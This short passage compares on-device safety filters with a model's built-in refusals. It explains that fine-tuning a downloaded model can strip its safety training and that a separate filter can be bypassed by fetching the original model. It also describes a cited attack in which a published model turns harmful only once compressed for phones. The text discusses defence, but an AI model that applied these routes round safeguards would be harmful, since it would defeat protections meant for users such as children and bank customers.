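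Built-in refusal can also be removed. Jaiswal and colleagues note that people can fine-tune a downloaded model until its safety training no longer works, and that nobody can monitor or repair every copy. But this takes some technical skill, or at least the effort of finding a version that someone else has altered. Bypassing a separate filter can be easier, since it may only require downloading the original model.

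A filter on a phone is most useful for people who are not trying to get around it, such as a child using a family tablet or a customer of a banking app. It can also protect users from a model that someone has tampered with. Nakka and colleagues describe an attack in which a published model behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful once someone compresses it for a phone. The model's own refusals would then fail, but a separate filter could still block the request.
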